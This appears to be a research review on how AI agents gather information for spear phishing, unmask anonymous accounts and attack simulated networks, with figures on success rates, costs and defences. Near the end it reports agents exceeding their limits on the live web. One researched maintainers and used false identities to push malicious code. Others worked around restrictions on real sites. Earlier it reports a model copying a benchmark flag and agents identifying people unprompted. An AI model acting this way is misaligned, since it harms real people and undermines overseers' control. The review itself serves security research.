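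*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 180 working adults in the US judged simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o wrote using one of four levels of information about the recipient. The lowest level gave only the recipient's employer. The second added their name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added a coworker's name and a shared project. Each participant saw emails at every level. The share who said they would open the link rose from 32% at the lowest level to 43% at the highest, but the two middle levels did not clearly differ from the lowest. The average rating for convincingness rose from 57 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64 at the highest.

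This is decent evidence that information matters when the writer stays the same. But participants knew the emails were fake, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from how they would really act. They had also supplied the details themselves, so the experiment measures the value of correct information. Some of that information, such as a shared project, might be hard for an outsider to find.

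Errors in personal details can cancel the benefit of including them. About a third of participants' comments on these details were negative, usually because a detail was wrong, vague or a poor fit for their job. An agent that confuses two people with the same name could produce an email that is less convincing than one with no personal details. Francia and colleagues also cite SpearSim, an earlier experiment in which people who wrote deceptive messages fooled more recipients when they had more information about their targets. This supports the view that personal information makes human-written deception more effective, but SpearSim did not test AI reconnaissance.

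### The economics of automated spear phishing

The evidence for throughput uplift is stronger. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the agent's work by hand for four people. They averaged about 23 minutes on research and 10 minutes on writing, so reconnaissance took roughly 70% of the time. Checking and correcting the agent's work took under three minutes, and full automation cost about four cents per email. The sample is very small, and the researchers tried to collect as much information as the agent did, which may be more than a fraudster needs.

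In the Braunschweig study, the AI system took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per email, while the human writer took seven minutes. The human's emails drew clicks at more than twice the rate, but the AI system still cost far less per click, at about $0.29. Each click on the human's emails would cost about $17 in labour at the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use ($34.55 an hour), or about $1.10 at their global average wage ($2.25 an hour).

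Heiding and colleagues go further and estimate profits. In their model, the expected profit from one email is

m × p × q − w × t − C

where m is the payoff from a successful fraud, p is the chance of a click, q is the chance that a click leads to a payoff, w is the hourly wage the fraudster could earn elsewhere, t is the time spent and C is the cost of sending the email and running the AI. They set m at $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%.

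With the middle value of q and the global wage, the model gives a profit of $98 an hour for full automation and $1.20 for human experts. According to the paper's summary, automation raises profitability by up to 50 times, but the ratio of the two profits is unstable because the experts' profit is so close to zero. At the global wage, the ratio is about 82 for the middle value of q and 36 for the highest, and it is meaningless for the lowest, where the experts lose money.

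A bigger problem is that the model counts 30 minutes of the experts' time for every email, although in the experiment they wrote one email and sent it to the whole group. Spreading those 30 minutes over the 24 recipients raises the experts' profit from $1.20 an hour to about $80, not far below the $98 for automation. The model in effect combines the time needed to research each recipient with the click rate of an email written without that research. Heiding and colleagues point out that a shared email works only when the recipients have a lot in common. Automation's main economic advantage is therefore in targeting people who have little in common, and the experiment did not test such a group.

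The model also includes a cost of $16,120 to build the system, based on 260 hours of work. At the global wage, a fraudster would need about 2,800 targets to recover that cost with the highest value of q, and about 46,000 with the lowest. Capable general-purpose agents have probably reduced this cost since then.

Generic emails cost almost nothing, so a fraudster gains from personalising only if the extra clicks are worth more than they cost. At Braunschweig, personalisation added about 4.5 clicks per hundred people for $3, or roughly $0.66 per extra click. Under Heiding and colleagues' assumptions, a click is worth $0.82 with the lowest value of q and $3.20 with the middle one. Personalisation would probably be profitable in both cases, but with the lowest q, a slightly smaller effect would eliminate the profit.

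These estimates leave out the work of turning a click into money, so the paper says its profit estimates are probably too high. They also assume defences stay the same. In the same paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. If that carried over to real inboxes, far fewer phishing emails would get through, but 18 legitimate emails are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 15%, which would make a filter unusable.

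### From clicks to losses

In both field studies, the link led to a harmless page about the research. A real victim would usually still have to enter a password or make a payment after clicking. With the middle value of q, 54% of recipients click the link in the automated emails, but only about 1.3% lose money.

The profit model also assumes that q is the same for every kind of email. Click rates would understate the value of reconnaissance if victims trust a sender who has an accurate profile of them and so may be more likely to continue after clicking, but would overstate it if personal details mostly attract curious people who become suspicious on the next page. Neither field study followed people past the click, so we can't tell from them which is true.

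The most common frauds can also differ from those that cause the largest losses. Francia and colleagues note that phishing and spoofing make up the largest share of complaints to the FBI, while business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier, has the highest median losses. Business email compromise may not involve a click, and the $136 average payoff is weak evidence about it. Detailed research on a company's staff is probably also most useful for this kind of fraud.

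Some researchers now measure more than clicks. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports also counting leaked passwords and reports to security staff. Reports matter because one employee's warning can protect colleagues. Among people in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not click, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while more said they would just delete it. If people behave this way at work, personalised attacks could go unnoticed for longer, and click rates would not show this.

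*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on romance scams. Participants chatted for a week with a human and with an AI agent, without knowing that one of them was an AI. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. According to *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), 46% complied with the AI and 18% with the human. Installing an app at a trusted contact's request is closer to a loss than clicking on a link. But the experiment tested conversation and did not compare researched targets with unresearched ones, so it does not show how much a profile adds to a scam's success.

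The recent studies of personalised email also used old models. Heiding and colleagues tested models from 2024, Francia and colleagues used GPT-4o and finished collecting data in May 2025, and Czybik and colleagues used models that were small even for the time. Newer systems would probably confuse one person with another less often and choose facts better, which is where the AI-written emails at Braunschweig seem to have fallen short. Czybik and colleagues treat the human writer's 24% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is little reason to think that one researcher spending seven minutes per person reached that limit.

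## Can agents identify people behind anonymous accounts?

Agents can identify some of the people behind anonymous accounts, for a few dollars each. They do best with people who have written a lot about themselves or published under their own names. We don't know how often they would identify someone who is careful to hide, because researchers can rarely check the answer in such cases.

The phishing studies all started from a known person. An attacker may instead start from a pseudonymous account and try to find out who writes it, perhaps for blackmail or harassment, or start from a name and look for accounts the person keeps separate from that name. Researchers call both deanonymisation. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) contains the most detailed measurement.

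### Tests with known answers

Researchers can only score an agent if they know who is behind the account, but people whose identity is known are usually not anonymous. Unmasking people who really are anonymous would also cause the harm the researchers are trying to study.

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn page in their public profile. They removed names, links and other directly identifying details, left in broader facts, and asked the agent, which had web access, to work out who each user was. They did not try to unmask any truly anonymous Hacker News or Reddit user. An ethics board at ETH Zurich approved the study, and the team did not release its code or data.

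The team also split each Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and tested whether an AI system could match them. This gives thousands of cases where the correct match is known, but two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate.

Later studies found other ways to get known answers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 fictional interviews from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference, that were never made public. One co-author had co-chaired the conference's programme and so could check who wrote each review using confidential records. That co-author ran all the tests on the reviews and never shared them with the rest of the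 team.

### Precision and recall

In the main test, the agent named the right person for 226 of the 338 users and the wrong person for 25. It gave no answer for 86. (These figures add up to 337, so one user is unaccounted for.)

Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct. The agent gave 251 names, of which 226 were right and 25 wrong, so its precision was 90% (95% interval 86–93%). Recall is the share of all targets that the agent correctly identified, which was 226 of 338, or 67%. Each figure is misleading without the other. An agent that named one user correctly and no one else would have 100% precision but only 0.3% recall.

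Lermen and colleagues also ran the agent on three smaller groups. Two were groups of Reddit users whose identities were public and whose profiles the researchers had edited in the same way. The third was a group of scientists. Anthropic, an AI developer, had interviewed them about their use of AI and published the interviews with identifying details partly removed.

| Group | Targets | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision | Recall |
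|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Reddit users asking for career advice | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

The precision figures for the small groups are very rough. For the academics, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 88%. The scientists' results are also less certain because nobody outside Anthropic had a list of who they were, so the researchers checked the agent's 11 answers by hand. They judged that nine fitted and rejected two because the interview contradicted them.

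Each profile cost between $1 and $4 to run. Dividing that by recall, as in the cost-per-success formula, gives about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification on Hacker News and $4 to $16 for the career-advice group, not including the cost of checking the answers.

### Larger matching tests

The agent's results give a single combination of precision and recall, but an attacker might accept fewer identifications to make fewer mistakes. To study this trade-off, Lermen and colleagues built a separate system that matches profiles against a fixed list of candidates.

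In one test, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision it found 45.1% of them, while an older method without language models found 0.1%. At 90% precision it found about 54%, so an attacker who insists on far fewer mistakes loses few matches. In another test, which split Reddit accounts' histories into two halves a year apart, the share matched at 99% precision rose from 0.2% to 38.4%. The system did much worse at matching people by their comments on films, finding only 2.8% at the same precision.

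The increase from 0.1% to 45.1% is an uplift over older software rather than over a human investigator. That software adapted a 2008 attack on anonymous film ratings, which needed structured data and was poorly suited to forum posts. A human investigator would surely do better than the software on any one profile, but not on 987 profiles with 89,000 candidates.

These tests also assumed that everyone on the first list had a match on the second. In reality, many people have no account to find, or have left nothing public that would connect them to it. If a share π of targets can be found, then

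precision = πr / [πr + πw + (1 − π)f]

where r is the share of findable people whom the system identifies correctly, w is the share of findable people whom it gets wrong, and f is the share of unfindable people for whom it names somebody anyway.

Take an invented example of a system for which r is 67%, w is 7% and f is 5%. Its precision is about 91% if everyone can be found, 56% if one person in ten can be found, and 12% if one in a hundred can.

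Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their system could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. The data can't really support this, because the estimate depends on the system having made no false matches among the roughly 5,000 tested accounts that had no match. A single false match would have reduced the estimated precision to about 4%. Even zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%, and at that rate precision would be under 2%.

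### Are people who hide harder to find?

The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so they had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. Lermen and colleagues accept that these users' edited profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". They also found that recall was lowest for the career-advice group, and they think this is because many of those users discussed software in general terms without mentioning their employers or projects.

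Their main reply is that recall may be too high, but that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to ordinary users, since there is no reason for a system that abstains when the evidence is weak to guess wrongly more often about them. When such a system does name someone, it should therefore usually be right. This is plausible but not well established. The rate of wrong guesses was 3% in the career-advice group, 7% among the Hacker News users and 20% among the academics, although the small numbers could explain much of that spread. Even if that rate stayed the same, the formula shows that precision would fall among people who are harder to find.

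They also argue that the methods worked in several quite different tests, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one kind of data. But most of those tests share the same weakness. A reader raised it in a comment on *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, the team's online summary, and another reader replied that the interviews came closest to a proper test because Anthropic had redacted them before publication.

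The interviews suggest much lower success rates. The nine scientists identified were among 33 who had talked about their past research, and they make up only 7% of the 125 scientists in the collection. Wen and Li examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's interviews, most of them with people in other occupations, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate can't be compared fairly with the 67% on Hacker News, because one interview usually reveals less than years of posts, and a correct match that nobody can verify counts as a failure. Still, 3.4% is probably a better guide than 67% to how often identification succeeds when someone has tried to protect the people in a text.

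The conference reviews are stronger evidence that a promise of anonymity may not protect people. The reviewers had written in confidence, yet Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, named the author of 55% of the reviews without using search tools. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its success rate rose to 76% when the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers. However, reviewers at such a conference have usually published a lot under their own names.

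Desai and colleagues also tested Reddit comments, and the model gave the right username for 31% of them. An attacker would still have to link the username to a real name. Nearly all of the correct answers were for writers already familiar to the model. It was right in all five repeated runs for 93% of comments by the users it rated most familiar, compared with 0.4% of comments by users entirely unfamiliar to it.

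### How much of the work did the search engine do?

Lermen and colleagues could not separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's. Some of the success may also have come from the model's memory, since developers probably train their models on Hacker News posts. Lermen and colleagues reply that models did better in their matching tests when given more time to reason, which memory alone would not explain. They add that memorised posts threaten privacy just as much as posts an agent looks up.

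Wen and Li ran four models with and without search, and all four were more accurate with it. But three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still identified 15–28% of the people in the fictional interviews without search. The best systems with search reached 47–48%. For two of the open-weight models, about half the correct identifications were names that the model had apparently produced before any search result mentioned them.

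Finding the right page was the harder part. Once the person's name appeared in a search result, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best system retrieved the name for only 53% of the interviews. Better searching could therefore raise success rates considerably.

These experiments measure how much a model improves when it can use a search engine, so they don't measure how much the model would help a person who already has one.

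### A human comparison

Lermen and colleagues write that the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. The human time is an estimate. No human investigators attempted the same 338 profiles, so the study did not measure how people and agents compare in time or cost. A skilled investigator might have been slower but identified more people, or might have given up on most of the profiles.

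Some of the same researchers have since compared an agent with professional investigators on a different task. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) gave the agent and the investigators the names of consenting volunteers and asked intrusive questions about them. The agent matched the investigators' results at one-eighteenth of the cost. Antipov (2026) gives the details in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, a Russian trade-press account. Three investigators correctly answered 55% of 88 questions about seven volunteers in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent did equally well for $16, and reached 78% when its budget rose to $70.

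This is decent evidence of a large saving. The baseline was strong because the investigators could use their usual paid databases and AI services. But they couldn't interview anyone or visit places as they normally would, and seven volunteers is a very small sample, no matter how many questions the researchers asked about each. The ratio of 18 also may not hold for anonymous accounts, where the investigator has no name to start from.

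### What false matches mean for the people named

In the main test, one in ten of the names the agent gave was wrong. If an attacker ran the same agent on 10,000 similar accounts and got the same rates, the agent would correctly identify about 6,700 people and name the wrong person for about 740 accounts. This would cost $10,000 to $40,000.

Precision gives every false match equal weight, although some can do far more harm than others. A fraudster who identifies the wrong person may only waste an email, but someone looking for a company's anonymous critic might get an innocent employee dismissed, and a stalker might start following a stranger. The person wrongly identified may never learn why they were targeted, and may find it hard to prove that they did not write the posts.

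Wrong answers also tend to name a particular person. In Wen and Li's tests, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but still settled on a wrong answer, and in 82% of those cases they named someone else. People with a job and background similar to the real author's are probably most at risk of being wrongly named.

Attackers can avoid many of these errors by using only the answers that a model marks as highly confident. When Wen and Li did this, precision rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest systems with search. Desai and colleagues found that 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model. An attacker who uses a weaker model, or doesn't care who gets hurt, will harm bystanders more.

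Even when an agent identifies the right person, it may get facts about them wrong. Antipov reports that almost 97% of the volunteers in the profiling study found at least one error in their own file. However, a close check of 20 volunteers' files found that only about 3% of the claims were false. In one file, the agent had mistaken a pet cat with a Facebook page for the volunteer's sister. In another, it cast unfounded doubt on the volunteer's professional achievements, which could do real damage if an employer believed it.

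### Defences

Lermen and colleagues advise platforms to limit bulk access to users' posts and to detect automated collection. They are less hopeful about AI developers blocking requests to identify people, because the individual steps look like ordinary work and nobody monitors open-weight models. Agents can also identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks involving anonymised data, and Claude 4.5 identified the person in 16 of 20 cases.

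Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 fictional interviews that at least one model had already solved. After they masked names of people, places and organisations with standard software, at least one model still identified 85% of the subjects. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better and cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it, so scoring only final answers would overstate the protection. Replacing true details with false ones reduced accuracy to 34%. Wen and Li warn that a defence which leads an attacker to somebody else only shifts the harm to that person.

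## What do cyber benchmarks show about gathering information on organisations?

Cyber benchmarks show that the best agents can explore a simulated company network well enough to take it over. They provide almost no evidence about how well agents research a company from outside, because the main benchmarks don't score that work separately.

### How benchmarks score an agent

In a CTF, the agent succeeds if it submits a hidden string, called the flag, and otherwise fails. The designers try to put the flag where an agent can reach it only by exploiting a particular weakness. The agent first has to gather information, such as what a machine is running, but it gets no credit for this.

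Agents spend about half their steps on this uncredited reconnaissance. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to label each step in 1,435 attempts by six recent models at 240 challenges. Reconnaissance accounted for 52% of the steps, compared with 19% for analysing weaknesses and 15% for exploiting them. The most common kind of reconnaissance was probing a live service, so the agents were mostly examining a machine directly rather than doing OSINT.

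A score based only on flags shows little about an agent's skill at reconnaissance. Suppose an agent gathers enough information in 50% of its attempts and completes the attack in 40% of those, so it solves 20% of challenges. If its successor solves 40%, the successor might be twice as good at reconnaissance or twice as good at exploitation. The score does set a lower limit on successful reconnaissance, because an agent that captures the flag in 40% of attempts must have gathered enough information in at least 40% of them.

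Cyber ranges give partial credit for unfinished attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. It reports how many steps each model completes on average and how often the model finishes the whole attack.

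AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this attack as running from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The ranges start with initial network access already gained, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), so "reconnaissance" here means exploring a network from inside, which MITRE's catalogue lists separately as "discovery". The agent doesn't have to choose a company, work out which of its systems face the internet, or find an employee to deceive.

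Benchmark designers could give partial credit for reconnaissance, as some already do for exploitation. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides exploitation into 16 measurable stages, on the grounds that a single pass-or-fail score hides the hardest parts. A similar scale for reconnaissance might award points for each correct fact about a target and deduct them for each false one.

### DeepMind's test in early 2025

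Rodriguez and colleagues did report a separate result for information gathering. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges that had never been public, and it solved 11. It solved both of the trivial challenges, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The results by skill were:

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security, such as avoiding detection | 40% |
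| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The information-gathering figure, 11.11%, is very uncertain. It matches one success in nine challenges, although the paper doesn't state the number of challenges, and one in nine would give a 95% interval from about 2% to over 40%. The category also combined three skills: OSINT, exploring a network, and deciding which of the files or other items found are worth pursuing. A model could be good at one and bad at the others.

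Many of the failures also came from small errors in command syntax or from repeated minor variations of an approach that had failed, and had little to do with judgement about a target. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfect syntax. The 11% therefore partly measures how clumsily an early-2025 model used its tools, and is a poor guide to current models.

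### What can 2026 models do?

Models improved very quickly on AISI's main range during 2026:

| Model | Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |

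The intervals use Wilson's method. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. The later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The Opus 5 result comes from that model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), as quoted in onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*.

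These results suggest that navigating a small, weakly defended network is no longer a major obstacle for the best models. Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts, and each success required it to identify the necessary machines and accounts.

Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, reported similar results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's model succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks, a type of challenge that also appeared in DeepMind's test. Rodriguez and colleagues noted that success on such challenges usually requires reconnaissance together with other skills. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in 59% of attempts at longer attack scenarios and solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. The older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts at the longer scenarios and solved 34 of the challenges.

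None of these results includes a separate score for reconnaissance. Irregular divides its shorter challenges into network attacks, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists five cyber evaluations of its own (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym), and its summary of results concentrates on finding and exploiting software flaws. The summary in Anthropic's later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has the same focus and highlights four of the same evaluations. The overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes the model's cyber capability as finding unknown flaws and developing ways to exploit them.

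This emphasis makes sense, because a model that can find new flaws in widely used software could do enormous damage, and researchers can check objectively whether an attack worked. But it means a developer could release a model that is much better at researching companies without any of these headline results reflecting the improvement.

### Why reconnaissance is widely studied but rarely measured

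According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), agents have turned reconnaissance from a fixed, rule-based process into a flexible one. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 74 studies in July 2026 for *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* and found that collecting and analysing information were the most studied stages of open-source intelligence work. Rodriguez and colleagues, by contrast, call reconnaissance under-researched.

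Building a system that gathers information is much easier than measuring how well it does so. Many of the studies describe a system and show some of its output, but far fewer compare that output with a list of correct answers. Palmieri and colleagues found that verification, the stage where someone checks the collected information, had received little attention. Much of the research also serves defenders who want information about attackers and their methods, which is a different task from gathering information about a company in order to attack it.

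More than 20 of the studies in the review raised invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often an OSINT system produced them end to end. That system, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had an error rate of 4% and failed to complete 11% of its tasks. It worked from a private, curated collection of documents, so its error rate on the open web could be much higher.

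The review somewhat overstates the size of the literature. Of its 74 studies, 14 are on unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, and Palmieri and colleagues checked only 48 for a measured rate of invented facts. They also selected the studies by hand, so another team might choose a different set. The profiling study of consenting volunteers described earlier provides a second measurement. About 3% of claims were false in the files that researchers checked closely, but the study covered people, not organisations.

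Palmieri and colleagues found no commonly used open benchmark for comparing OSINT agents. Most studies used private data, so other researchers can't rerun them. One exception used a public collection of Twitter posts about security threats. GPT-4 was good at deciding which posts were relevant, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the seven chatbots tested were about 25% worse than specialised models at picking out particular names and technical details. An attacker would need those details, so a system can score well on judging relevance and still gather poor information about a target.

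The choice of task can reverse the conclusion. On a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, GPT-4o scored 91%, compared with an average of 72% for 30 human experts. Another study tested models on tasks that follow the real work of security analysts, who sort through articles, search for more information and write reports, and none of the models did all of this adequately. Both results concern older models, but the difference between them is a good reason not to substitute a knowledge test for a test of reconnaissance.

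### Saturation and leaked answers

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that their scores are no longer useful for comparing them. AISI's suite of shorter tasks is nearly saturated. It contains six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

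Saturated benchmarks can hide large differences between models. In Irregular's tests on simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was only six percentage points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, because the older model already scored 94%. On Irregular's harder challenges, which use real software and hardware, the newer model solved 2.5 times as many as the older one. The research group Epoch AI likewise explains in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* that nearly saturated benchmarks hid a large difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Agents have also solved every challenge from RAND's human trial.

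Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. Many challenges and their written solutions are public, so a model may reproduce the answer from its training data or find it online during the test. Milner and colleagues describe an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to its target but copied the flag from the organisers' public solution. An ordinary scoring system would have counted this as a success.

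Such clear cases were rare. Of the 1,056 flags that agents obtained, about 73% followed an attack that the agent had visibly carried out, and another 11% came from reasoning that human reviewers judged sound. The remaining 16% had neither kind of support, usually because the flag was visible without the intended attack. Only 17 flags (1.6%) came from the model's memory or from looking up the answer.

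The true effect of memory is probably larger, because a model that remembers how a challenge works can still carry out the attack and appear to have worked out the solution. Milner and colleagues also cite a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of challenges but 6.3% of challenges from live competitions. Leaked answers may explain some of that gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder.

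Memory is an even greater problem for tests that ask questions. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on a public exercise in which security staff use a company's records to investigate two simulated attacks. When they also asked the questions without providing the records or any tools, GPT-5.5 still earned 55% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50%, while Claude Fable 5 earned only 15%.

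A test of OSINT on a real company would have the same weakness, because a model may already know who runs a large company and what software it uses. Running every question once without tools, as Kassianik and colleagues did, is an easy way to measure how much searching adds.

### Targets without defenders

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and agents are not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. An agent can therefore examine every machine in turn without trying to avoid detection. On a real network, this might alert the security team early in the attack. AISI therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks that the attacker has already entered. It plans to build ranges with monitoring and active defences.

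The lack of defenders probably makes agents look considerably better at active probing than they are, because companies can detect probing. It matters much less for passive research, which companies rarely see.

Passive research is also difficult because public information may be false or out of date. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested OSINT agents only on material assumed to be genuine. In an experiment they cite, ten professional threat analysts judged invented reports about cyberattacks true about as often as real ones. The sample was small, and the experiment didn't test an agent. Still, a company could mislead a careless agent by publishing false details about its systems, and current benchmarks don't measure how often that would work.

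### Scores that ignore cost

Most benchmarks report how many challenges a model can solve with a generous budget. An attacker who wants to research thousands of companies may care more about the cost of each success. Kassianik and colleagues measured both on Cybench, a set of 39 public hacking challenges, each of which they ran three times per model:

| Model | Spending limit per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
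|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94% | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86% | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76% | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76% | $1.06 |

The costs in the table are recalculated and are a third of those in the paper, which gives $1.16 for GPT-5.5, for example. The paper appears to divide spending on all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. The Opus 4.8 run cost $94.58, which is more than a single round could have cost under the $2.10 limit. The correction doesn't change how the models compare.

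With the limits shown, Opus 4.8 and the cheaper DeepSeek run had the same success rate, but each success cost about three times as much with Opus 4.8. The budget can change which model looks better. When the researchers counted only successes costing $0.80 or less, Opus 4.8's success rate fell to 56%, below DeepSeek v4 Flash's 76%.

Extra successes also become more expensive. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 added 12 successes for about $18. That is roughly $1.50 each, compared with an average of $0.34 per success under the lower limit. Probably only an attacker who needed one particular organisation would pay the higher price.

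More spending helped much less in the exercise with company records. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agents did well by choosing the right records and searches rather than by running more searches. Reconnaissance may be more like this exercise than like a hacking challenge, because the agent has to decide which of many sources to consult and when it has learned enough. If so, good judgement would matter more than a large budget. But this result comes from one model on one public exercise, and the costs exclude the time a person would spend checking the results.

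Refusals and test conditions can also change a score greatly. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% at first and 87% after OpenAI verified the evaluators' account, although other conditions may have changed between the two runs. Milner and colleagues tested six models on Cybench and got a median success rate of 36%, while Kassianik and colleagues tested five of the same models and got rates between 44% and 94%. The two teams ran the models with different software and budgets, and a connection failure affected at least one of Milner and colleagues' attempts.

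On AISI's much longer range, a full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far as Opus 4.5. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost $1.19 but did not get as far. These prices are low compared with 20 hours of an expert's time. But AISI doesn't report how much of the money was spent on exploring the network, so these figures can't be used to estimate the cost of reconnaissance.

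### Testing on the live web

The obvious way to test OSINT is to let an agent use the internet, but recent incidents show that agents may then take unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in July in which seven models made 122 attempts at two ranges with open internet access. In ten of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 attempts.

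In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. A maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. In some attempts, an error in the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as impossible without exceeding its limits, but agents also behaved this way when the instructions were correct.

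The case is an accidental observation of reconnaissance on an organisation. The agent decided, without being instructed to, that information about particular people would help it reach its goal. The case shows that an agent may take this approach, but not how accurate the agent's research was or how often such research would help.

In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which suggests that telling an agent to leave real sites alone is not enough of a safeguard.

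Researchers could instead save a copy of part of the web and let agents search only that. Every model would then see the same pages, so a higher score would reflect a better model and not a change in the search results. They could also remove published solutions, and no agent could contact a real person. The main drawback is that an agent can find only what somebody thought to save. If it looks for information in an unexpected but sensible place, the page will be missing, and the test will underestimate the agent's ability. Interactive pages also work badly in a saved copy, and the copy soon becomes outdated.

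Inventing a company and building websites about it would make scoring easier. Researchers would know every true fact, so they could calculate precision and recall and count the claims a model made up, and no model could have memorised the answers. But the invented company's records would probably be too tidy. Real organisations leave old pages, contradictory records and traces of other firms with similar names, and sorting through these is much of the difficulty.

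Limited access to the live web would be a reasonable compromise for testing passive reconnaissance. Researchers could block agents from sending messages, filling in forms or creating accounts without making the task much less realistic, but the network would have to enforce those limits. AISI is building finer controls of this kind into its ranges, and it now requires its teams to justify giving an agent internet access. The companies being researched should also agree to take part, since even an agent that only reads will collect information about their staff.

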